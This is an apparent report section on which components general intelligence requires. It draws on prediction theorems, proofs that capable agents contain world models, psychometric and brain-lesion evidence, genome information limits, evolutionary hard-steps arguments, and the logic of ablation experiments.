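AIXI relies on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. This method quickly learns to predict any sequence a computer could produce, but it is impossible to compute. In 2006, Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no equally simple method with similar power can run on a computer.

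Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat gets every bit of the simple sequence 101010… wrong.

For every predictor, there is a sequence it always gets wrong. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor, reading its guess and outputting the opposite bit. The program consists of the predictor plus a few fixed instructions, so its sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the extra instructions take 50, the sequence has a complexity of 1,050 or less. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n − c, where c is the fixed length of the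 extra instructions. Legg also proved that some predictor only slightly more complex than n can learn all of these sequences.

The bound depends on requiring the predictor to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A simple program that looks for repetition can learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block is a million random bits long. Legg also found one simple predictor that, given unlimited time, learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. For the hundredth bit, that allows about 10³⁰ steps. Only sequences that are practically impossible to generate require a complex predictor, so the bound matters little for the sequences an agent is likely to meet. Running time does matter in practice. Legg's simple predictor is hopelessly slow, and he notes that a similar bound holds if the measure of complexity includes running time.

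Even if a general system has to be complex, its developers may not have to design that complexity themselves. Legg's bound applies to the program before it sees the sequence, so what the program learns from the sequence doesn't help to meet the bound, but information from earlier training can. Under the theorem, a trained language model counts as one program consisting of its code and its parameters. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters occupies 1.6 trillion bits, whereas the code that defines and trains it might take a few million. Most of the model's complexity would then have come from the training text and the random numbers used in training. The theorem therefore sets no minimum number of parts that developers must invent. A similar question arises for brains, whose built-in design has to fit into the genome.

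Complexity alone is also not enough. A file of 1.6 trillion random bits would easily meet the complexity requirement but would predict nothing. Legg showed that n bits are nearly enough by using a predictor that contains one enormous number, the count of all programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. The predictor uses this count to determine when it has found all the programs worth considering. No general procedure can calculate the count, so a system could hardly learn it from ordinary training data.

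Legg's last theorem limits what people can prove about very general predictors. Once n exceeds a certain size, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, mathematicians working in any given consistent formal system cannot take a particular predictor and prove that it learns every sequence up to complexity n, even if it does. He concludes that work on very general prediction and reinforcement learning must at some point become mainly experimental. Developers could still find out by testing that a system does well on the tasks they care about, but they should not expect a mathematical proof of its generality.

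### Recovering a causal model from decisions

Legg's bound concerns how much information a general system must contain, but leaves open what that information is about. Richens and Everitt (2024) addressed this question in *Robust agents learn causal world models* by asking whether an agent that must cope with changes in its surroundings needs a causal model, meaning knowledge of which things influence which others and how strongly. Correlations are not enough to provide this knowledge. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain.

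The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent makes only one decision, which does not change the part of the environment that determines its score. No single decision can be best in all circumstances, since there would then be nothing to learn. The agent must also decide well after every "local intervention", such as fixing or shifting a variable's value, and after every random mixture of such interventions. It knows which change has taken place. The analyst trying to recover the causal model knows what the variables are and how the agent is scoring, but observes only the agent's decisions.

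Suppose a controller at a waterworks must either treat or release each batch of water without testing it. It scores 1 for treating dirty water or releasing clean water, and 0 otherwise. An analyst wants to infer from the controller's behaviour how often a filter produces clean water. She tells the controller that a fraction q of the batches will pass through the filter and that she will contaminate the rest. If filtered water is clean with probability p, releasing a batch scores q × p on average and treating it scores 1 − q × p. As she raises q, the best controller switches from treating to releasing when q × p = 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.625, she can calculate that p = 0.8.

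She then removes the filter and repeats the experiment. Now the controller switches at q = 0.833, so p = 0.6. She can infer from the controller's decisions alone that the filter causes the chance of clean water to rise from 60 to 80 percent.

Richens and Everitt apply this procedure to one variable after another to prove that an optimal agent's decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences its score. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the results but never their average.

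If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong. A controller whose average score may be up to 0.05 below the best possible could switch anywhere from q = 0.594 to q = 0.656, so the analyst's estimate of p could fall between 0.76 and 0.84. For small shortfalls, the largest possible error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

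Few real agents, people included, cope with every possible change to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem doesn't establish this. The theorem also assumes that an agent's decisions don't change its environment, which excludes most robots and other systems that act on the world. Later research has addressed this gap. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, the 2026 overview, cites a paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" here means that decisions affect the score through the environment.

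### Recovering a world model from goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a related result for agents that act over many steps. They treat the environment as a finite set of states, where each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. They call any approximation of those probabilities a world model.

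The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The agent's failure rate δ limits how far it may fall behind the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.5, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.4. The limit applies to every goal up to a maximum depth n.

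The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.7, after which the door closes again. Before pressing it ten times, the robot must switch on a red or a green lamp. If it chooses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it chooses green, it succeeds if the door opens more often than that. The analyst poses this goal with different values of k.

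| k | Chance of success with red (at most k openings) | Chance of success with green (more than k) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best robot chooses green up to k = 6 and red from k = 7. The analyst estimates the probability by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of presses. This gives 6.5/10 = 0.65, while the true probability is 0.7. With a hundred presses, the robot would switch at k = 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

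A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 has more freedom. At k = 6 it may choose red, because 35 percent is more than half of 65 percent. At k = 7 it may still choose green. At k = 5 and k = 8, only the better choice is good enough. Its first switch to red must therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, so its choices still give a rough estimate of how often the button works, either 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

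|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten presses correspond to a goal of depth 21, because each press counts as two subgoals and the lamp as one. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.20. At depth 201 it is at most 0.065, and at depth 2,001 at most 0.02. An agent that keeps its failure rate below a fixed limit on very long tasks must therefore have accurate information about its environment, even if it fails often.

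An agent could meet the competence requirement and still be badly wrong about rare events, such as an unlikely accident. If the button worked once in a thousand presses, the bound at depth 21 would allow an error of 0.014, fourteen times the true probability.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. To choose between two buttons for a single press, an agent needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. It would choose the same button whether the chances were 90 and 80 percent or 2 and 1 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that no limits on the probabilities can be inferred from the behaviour of a perfect agent of this kind.

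This exception covers only agents that pick a best action without doing more. It doesn't cover a language model in pre-training, even though the training program scores the model on one next word at a time, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. These probabilities make up a model of text. Researchers disagree about whether language models also have a model of the world that the text describes, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun is among those who argue that they lack one.

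### What "contain" means in the theorem

A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions, and the theorem implies that someone who knew the policy could calculate the environment's probabilities from it. The agent doesn't have to store those probabilities in a separate part or use them to plan. Even an astronomically large table listing a good action for every goal and history would count as containing a world model. In this report's terms, the theorem shows that certain information is necessary, in whatever form the system holds it, but does not identify a necessary mechanism.

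This result bears on an old argument among roboticists, in which Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from acting and perceiving without any internal representation. Richens and colleagues have shown that a general agent must have the information a world model contains, and they conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. But engineers could still build an agent without designing any part of it as a model, and it might meet the theorem's conditions anyway. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. People who disagree about whether AI needs a world model may therefore be arguing about different claims.

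The experiment in the 2025 paper also leaves Brooks's proposal largely untested. Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience in it. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Recovery worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents already used an explicit world model to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that an analyst can recover a model from behaviour alone, but it does not show that an agent built without a model acquires one.

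### Objections and extensions

One objection is that the lamp-and-button goals are close to questions about probability, so it is unsurprising that an agent that does well on them has information about probabilities. A system trained to tidy rooms or write software may never face such a task. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only about n such goals rather than all possible ones, that their experiment used a simpler set, and that many other sets of tasks would probably work. They have not shown that the tasks companies use to train AI systems would work.

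Competence is also patchier than the theorem assumes. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent does not meet the competence requirement, an analyst can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would look competent, and could not tell from the behaviour alone which model was true. The paper argues that general agents are usually close to optimal only at certain critical points, such as bottlenecks that many routes pass through. Its own theorem certifies the agent's information about those points separately. More realistically, then, a general system has accurate information where its success depends on it, and perhaps no reliable information elsewhere.

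The real world also violates the original result's assumptions about the environment. An agent can't see much of it, and the result assumes that an agent can return to any state, which is not true after it breaks a vase. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment or act partly at random. It also covers less general agents, though it notes cases in which an optimal agent does not need the true probabilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) is related work on robust decisions under uncertainty. These extensions make it less likely that the original result depended on a convenient simplification.

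What an agent must know depends on what "general" means. In the 2025 theorem the agent faces new goals in an unchanging environment, while in the 2024 theorem the environment changes. For example, a lamp and a fan may always come on together because the lamp's circuit powers the fan. If the wiring never changes, an agent can plan well knowing only that they come on together. If someone might disconnect one of them, the agent also needs to know which one powers the other. Richens and colleagues show that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals. Part of a causal model is therefore necessary only if general intelligence is defined to include coping with changed environments.

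### Could training produce a world model unasked?

The theorems suggest a way for general intelligence to emerge accidentally. If developers train a system on a varied set of tasks, it can do them all well only if it has acquired information about how the world works, and that information is useful for many other tasks. Richens and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of abilities that appear in AI systems without specific training. On this account, the system would acquire a world model even though the developers rewarded only success at the training tasks.

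One gap in the argument is that an agent may have information without being able to use it. The robot with the lamps, for example, might have merely memorised the right lamp for each value of k. An analyst could work out from its choices how often the button opens the door. Yet if someone asked the robot to leave the room, it might not know to keep pressing the button. To turn the information into new behaviour, it would also need some method of planning, which the theorem does not guarantee. Richens and colleagues therefore claim only that such knowledge is enough to generalise "in principle".

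Another gap, which Richens and Everitt stress, is that an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee that training will produce one. If the training data fit two causal models equally well, no amount of training on those data alone can reliably pick the right one. A system that had seen only records of the lamp and the fan coming on together could not tell which powers which. It would then fail when someone changed the wiring, so it would not be robust and the theorem would not apply to it.

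The theorems apply to agents of any architecture, however they are trained. This generality makes them proofs of necessity, but it also means they cannot show which architecture will acquire a world model, how much data or computing power that will take, or whether it will happen in the next training run. The error bound falls smoothly as the agent masters longer goals, with no point at which general intelligence suddenly appears.

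The results also give some reason to think accidental emergence would be difficult. Since a general agent must have learned how its environment works, becoming general is at least as hard as learning that. Richens and colleagues argue that in many real settings no agent can learn an accurate enough model in advance, so it would have to keep learning as it acted. If they are right, general competence in such settings requires continual learning, and how fast the agent can gather experience limits its progress.

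Even if present systems lack a world model, that is weak grounds for ruling out emergence, because training for broad competence rewards whatever brings a system closer to having one. A gap in the training data would be stronger evidence. If the data cannot distinguish between two causal models, a system that learns only from that data cannot perform reliably on tasks that depend on the difference. This limit would no longer hold once developers let the system run its own experiments or added text reporting the result of one.

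## What brains and evolution show about the parts of intelligence

Humans are the only known example of a system whose components are certainly sufficient for general intelligence. The theorems about capable agents apply to every possible design, so researchers can learn little from them about how a particular one works. Psychologists and neuroscientists can study the human design more directly by comparing people's abilities and examining what they lose after brain injuries. Biologists can investigate how human intelligence arose without a designer.

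### Three explanations of the general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* ranks it among the most replicated findings in psychology. Factor analysis, the method behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, can summarise the pattern with a single general factor, *g*, but does not explain why the pattern exists. Three competing explanations imply different minimal sets of components.

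Charles Spearman, who first described the pattern, attributed it to a single capacity he thought of as mental energy. Others have proposed mental speed, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* recounts. If *g* is a single capacity, a minimal set could be just that capacity and a few ways of taking in and storing information. One improvement to that capacity would raise nearly every ability at once, so general intelligence could arrive suddenly.

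In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that there is no such capacity and that abilities correlate because they help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that van der Maas borrowed his equations from ecology, where they describe species that benefit each other. With two abilities, growth stops when

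x₁ = K₁ + M × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M × x₁.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the final levels of the two abilities, K₁ and K₂ are the levels each would reach alone, and M is how strongly each ability helps the other. If M is 0.5, a child whose K₁ and K₂ are both 10 reaches 20 in both abilities. A second child with a K₁ of 14 and the same K₂ reaches 25.3 in the first ability and 22.7 in the second. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final scores still correlate at 0.8, so a psychologist would find a strong general factor even though the children have no general capacity.

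Under this theory, known as mutualism, a minimal set has to include the ways abilities strengthen one another as well as the abilities themselves. A machine could have every ability on a list and still fall short because those abilities do not strengthen one another. Whether an ability is necessary also becomes a question of degree. If the second ability never develops, the first stops at 10 instead of 20, and 10 might or might not be enough.

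Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a third explanation, process overlap theory, in 2016. In this theory, each test draws on several mental processes, and scores correlate because different tests share some of these processes. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that no single process is involved in every test item. The widely shared processes are mostly executive, such as updating what one has in mind or suppressing a tempting wrong answer. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one of these general processes cannot make up for weakness in another, but processes within a narrower domain, such as vision, can compensate for each other.

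Suppose a puzzle requires both updating and suppression, and someone succeeds at updating 90 percent of the time and at suppression 30 percent of the time. If the two are independent, she solves 27 percent of such puzzles. Perfect updating would raise this only to 30 percent, but improving suppression to 90 percent would raise it to 81 percent. If human abilities work like this, several executive processes are close to necessary for broad competence, and many of the specialised processes are interchangeable. An unplanned improvement in the weakest executive process could then greatly improve performance on many tasks.

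Researchers have tested mutualism by following people over time. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than either a model with a single general factor or one in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same in 227 children aged six to eight in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019). They also used simulations to check that such data could have favoured the rival models.

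These are good reasons to doubt that a single capacity explains everything. But both studies followed only two abilities, and neither tested whether changing a child's vocabulary improved her reasoning. Mutualism and process overlap could both be true, since executive processes may limit performance at any age while abilities help each other to develop. We therefore can't tell from the general factor how many parts human intelligence has.

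### What brain injuries show

Brain injuries come closer to an experiment because they disable part of the brain. Much of this research concerns fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Solving such problems activates the multiple-demand system, a network in the frontal and parietal lobes that is active during many different difficult tasks. Some language regions lie right beside this network, so an injury can easily damage both.

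Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tried to separate the two in 80 patients who had suffered a localised brain injury as adults. They scanned 63 healthy volunteers during a memory task and 220 while reading, and used the scans to map how likely each point in the brain was to belong to each network. They laid each patient's injury over these maps to estimate how much of each network the patient had lost. They then compared the patient's score on two puzzle tests with the score expected before the injury, given age and a test of reading or pronunciation.

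Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand system had lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30). Damage to the language system had no detectable relationship with it (0.04). When patients had a minute to list words beginning with a given letter, damage to the language system predicted poor performance, but damage to the multiple-demand system did not. In 2010, Woolgar and colleagues had already found in the same patients that damage to frontal or parietal regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage to the temporal lobes did not.

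The study is evidence against the view that adults use language to reason. This evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests, because a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only 9 percent of the differences between patients. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia (a loss of language after brain damage), who would have provided the hardest test. Woolgar and colleagues point to other studies in which people with severe aphasia were still capable of many forms of complex thought. They also accept that language may help build some abilities during childhood. A component can therefore be necessary to acquire general intelligence but not to use it later.

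Other lesion studies also find that the frontal lobes matter, but they differ on which regions are involved. Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010) linked *g* in 241 patients to a network of frontal and parietal regions and the fibres that connect them, in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* criticises earlier studies for using tests that do not measure fluid intelligence specifically. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*, its own analysis pointed to a mainly right frontal set of regions rather than a wider network.

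### Growing up without episodic memory

In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with severely impaired episodic memory, the memory of particular events in their lives. All three had damage to both hippocampi, brain structures important for memory. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* reports that the injuries occurred at birth, age four and age nine, and that the patients' hippocampi had between 43 and 61 percent of the normal volume. The patients nevertheless reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge, according to *Slowly learned but not forgotten*.

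One of them, known as Jon, attended an ordinary school until he was 18. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* gives his verbal IQ as 108, slightly above average, and describes his language and executive abilities as normal. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, call such cases a conundrum because the patients forget the events of their lives but still learn general facts from those events.

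The condition is still a serious disability. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that children who have it lose their belongings, get lost in familiar places and depend heavily on relatives and teachers. Jon found it difficult to work and eventually became a gardener's assistant. Whether he counts as having every component of general intelligence depends on whether the definition emphasises what a person can learn or how well they cope alone over weeks and months.

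If a person acquires language and knowledge without episodic memory, then episodic memory is not necessary for acquiring them. But if a patient can no longer reason after losing a brain region, that shows only that her brain needed the region to reason. Another brain or a machine might reason without it.

Compensation complicates even the first inference. If either of two regions can store facts, a patient who loses only one can still learn them. A researcher who sees only such patients might conclude that the brain needs neither region, although someone who lost both would learn no facts. Some of Jon's hippocampal tissue remains and may still work. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* mentions a suggestion that shrinkage of about 40 percent already means the loss of nearly all hippocampal neurons, but it also cites researchers who doubt that such patients learn facts entirely normally.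 A young brain may also reorganise itself so that other regions take over. Later research found similar cases after injuries in middle childhood and early adolescence, so any such reorganisation cannot depend on an injury at birth. Relatives who remind a child of appointments also compensate from outside the brain, much as a harness does for a language model.

Jon forgets events but remembers facts, so he is not a precedent for a system that retains nothing, such as GPT-5, which scored zero on long-term memory storage. Henry Molaison is a closer comparison. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, a surgeon removed much of both his hippocampi and some surrounding tissue. He could still converse and scored normally on intelligence tests, but he could barely learn new facts. His case shows that a mind can keep using what it has learned after it loses most of its ability to learn more. If general intelligence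 is defined as requiring learning across a wide range of tasks, he had lost part of it.

### From apes to humans

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. She found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected in a primate brain of that size, and concluded that it is a scaled-up primate brain. The total number of neurons cannot be the most important factor for intelligence, since an African elephant has about three times as many as a human. But the elephant has fewer than 6 billion in its cerebral cortex, while a human has about 16 billion.

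If more neurons of the usual kind were enough to turn an ape into a human, evolution did not have to add a new component. By analogy, AI developers might reach general intelligence by enlarging an existing design. But a neuron count does not measure how the neurons connect. Woolgar and colleagues mention that some researchers suspect the growth of the multiple-demand system in particular was what mattered.

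Others give more credit to culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out that European explorers with large brains and good equipment repeatedly starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked knowledge that the locals had built up over generations. People with brains of roughly modern size also lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote. On this view, much of what looks like individual intelligence is skill at learning from others, combined with the knowledge available to learn. A third group thinks language made the crucial difference, either because people think in it or because it lets them pass on knowledge. The lesion studies count against the first reason but not the second.

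These explanations imply different things for machines. If brain size was decisive, computing power is the thing to watch. If culture was decisive, a model trained on a large part of the world's writing has already received much of what separates a modern person from a Stone Age one, and the question is whether it can add to that knowledge. The two explanations are hard to separate because brain size and culture probably reinforced each other, and nobody can rerun human evolution with a bigger brain but no culture.

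Comparisons with other animals also show the limits of a checklist of abilities. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found no higher cognitive ability in humans without some precursor in other species. Apes use tools, solve problems, follow another's gaze and learn from each other. An analyst who marked abilities only as present or absent would find few gaps in a chimpanzee and could easily overestimate how close it is to human capabilities.

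### Crows and octopuses

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) look at animals to learn which parts of intelligence evolve easily. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and tool use. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

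Evolution produced complex learning, memory and tool use several times, so it is unlikely that any of them required extraordinary luck once simple nervous systems existed. Some birds use tools without the layered cortex of mammals, and some octopuses do so with most of their neurons in their arms, so tool use requires neither a layered cortex nor a centralised brain.

Shulman and Bostrom caution that a crow's brain might work in a way that cannot scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program cannot grow into a general reasoner. They add that all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons might have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages but all rely on proteins already present in a common ancestor. No second species has evolved intelligence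 like ours, so the step from crow to human could still be difficult. It could also be easy, if the first species to take it tends to crowd out the others.

### How much design fits into a genome

The human genome is a sequence of about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries at most 2 bits of information:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes.

A person inherits two copies of the genome, but they are so similar that the second adds little information. The instructions for building the whole body, including the brain, therefore take up about as much space as the data on a compact disc.

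A full wiring diagram of the brain would not fit in the genome. Specifying which of the brain's 86 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 36 bits. If a brain has 100 trillion connections, a rough but common estimate, the list would take 450 terabytes, or about 580,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain, and learning and chance determine most of the details.

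The genome's 775 megabytes limit how much design evolution could build in, but they don't limit how complicated the result can be, because short rules can generate large structures. They also don't limit what experience adds. Someone who permanently retained just 10 bits per second during 16 waking hours a day would have stored about 525 megabytes by the age of 20, two thirds as much as her genome contains. The genome is also not a complete plan by itself, because it depends on a living cell to read it.

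The figure gives some support to the view that general intelligence needs only a modest design and a great deal of learning, but it does not show that today's AI designs suffice. The code that defines and trains a language model might take up a few million bits, about a thousandth of the genome. The genome may encode many mechanisms that engineers still lack, or almost all of it may concern matters other than intelligence. Nobody knows how many of the 775 megabytes a general learner needs.

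### Evolution as a precedent for engineers

Unguided evolution produced general intelligence, so it seems that engineers should be able to produce it deliberately, or even by accident. David Chalmers and Hans Moravec have argued that evolution's success shows that human-level AI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom examine two versions of this argument. The first is that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, doing so cannot be too hard for engineers. The second is that engineers could produce it by running evolution on a computer.

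The second version requires enormous computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the nervous systems alive at one time contain about 10²⁵ neurons, ten times their figure for insects alone. Simulating a billion years of this in one year, at 1,000 calculations per second for each neuron, would take about 10³⁷ calculations per second. Their full range runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on the detail of the simulation, and the fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. The task would still be far out of reach with a reduction of 10⁵, but a home computer could do it with a reduction of 10²⁵.

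Both versions also assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth may be no evidence for this, because of an observation selection effect, which means that people can observe only the cases that produced observers. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wondered about the question would live on a planet where it did.

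Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, a fair coin decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 percent chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence that more people exist. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and learning your room number makes the two equally likely.

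The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a world where it does contains vastly more observers. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the assumption multiplies the odds of that view by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence. Many people find it hard to accept that so little evidence could settle a question about biology. The assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if one gives that idea any chance at all. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the existence of humans is no evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve, so an analyst has to rely on evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee we would find, such as the intelligence of crows and octopuses, or the timing of events in Earth's history.

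### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, which is late in the period when it can support life. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. But if it usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, it should mostly appear late on the few planets where it appears at all. Carter proposed that the evolution of intelligence required one or more hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the time available.

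As a simpler case, suppose burglars have one hour to open a lock by trial and error. One kind of lock takes ten hours on average, and another takes a thousand years. Very few burglars open the second kind in time, but those who do take about half an hour on average, almost the same as those who open the first. So we can learn almost nothing about how hard a step was from how long it took in the cases that succeeded.

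They do reveal something about the number of steps. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of the mth of n hard steps as

m × T / (n + 1),

where T is how long the planet remains habitable. If T is 5.7 billion years and n is 4, the last step comes after 4.56 billion years on average, close to when humans appeared. The estimate depends heavily on T. Carter first assumed 10 billion years and concluded that there were only one or two hard steps, but with shorter estimates of T, he was discussing a larger number by the time he wrote *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

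Watson points out that some steps take a long time to have their full effect. For example, bacteria began producing oxygen hundreds of millions of years before it accumulated in the air. If such delays add up to 1.5 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, note that cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953 to describe how cells accumulate mutations. Cancer researchers can study many patients, though, while evolutionary biologists have only one planet to study.

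Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps and that environmental conditions delayed evolution. Humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere did not reliably reach until about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history had passed. They also doubt that events that seem to have happened only once were improbable. An early success may have prevented later ones, or the other cases may have left no trace. For example, an amoeba acquired its own photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would recognise them as a second case. Mills and colleagues present their proposal as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

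In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Robin Hanson accepts that each transition might have been delayed until conditions were right, but objects that this leaves two facts unexplained. The major transitions are spaced fairly evenly, at intervals similar to the time life has left on Earth, as the hard-steps model predicts. And no other civilisation is visible, which would be surprising if intelligence evolved reliably. The oxygen explanation also does not explain why humans appeared only in the last tenth of one percent of the 400 million years during which the air was suitable. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have evolved much earlier in that period, so he counts the origin of humans as an unlikely step.

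Much of this dispute is irrelevant to AI, because two of the leading candidates for hard steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the complex cell, and engineers don't need either. The relevant question for them is whether the evolution of brains included a hard step. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were four hard steps and the last was the origin of humans, the chance that any of the other three fell within the same six million years is about 0.4 percent. But we can't infer from the model how hard that one step was.

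It also misses the possibility that evolution gets stuck with an early design. Suppose simple nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one design in a million can later develop into a human-like brain, and whichever design comes first takes over. Evolution would then reach a dead end on most planets, and on the few where it didn't, its timing would look no more rushed than it does on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom concede that engineers could get stuck in the same way, though they think people are better than evolution at abandoning one design for another.

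## Removing and adding parts to find out which are necessary

Engineers can rebuild an AI system with a part missing as often as they can afford to, which biologists cannot do with a human brain. Researchers call it an ablation when they remove a part to see what the system can no longer do. They can also add a part to a system that fails, or start with a very small system and see how far it gets.

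Experiments that remove one component at a time can mislead. In the toy case of components A, B and C, a system needs A and either B or C. If it has all three, it fails when A is removed but still works when only B or only C is removed. An analyst who ran just these tests would conclude that only A matters. She would have to remove B and C together to learn that the system needs at least one of them.

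If a system still works after a part is removed, the remaining parts are sufficient. If it fails, they are not, but a different design might work without the missing part. Adding parts has the same limitation, because when a new part makes a failing system work, some other part might have done so too. The parts of a small working system are also sufficient, and there is less room for unnecessary ones among them.

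The number of experiments grows quickly as well. Ten components allow 10 single removals, 45 removals of pairs and 1,024 combinations in all.

### How biologists built a minimal cell

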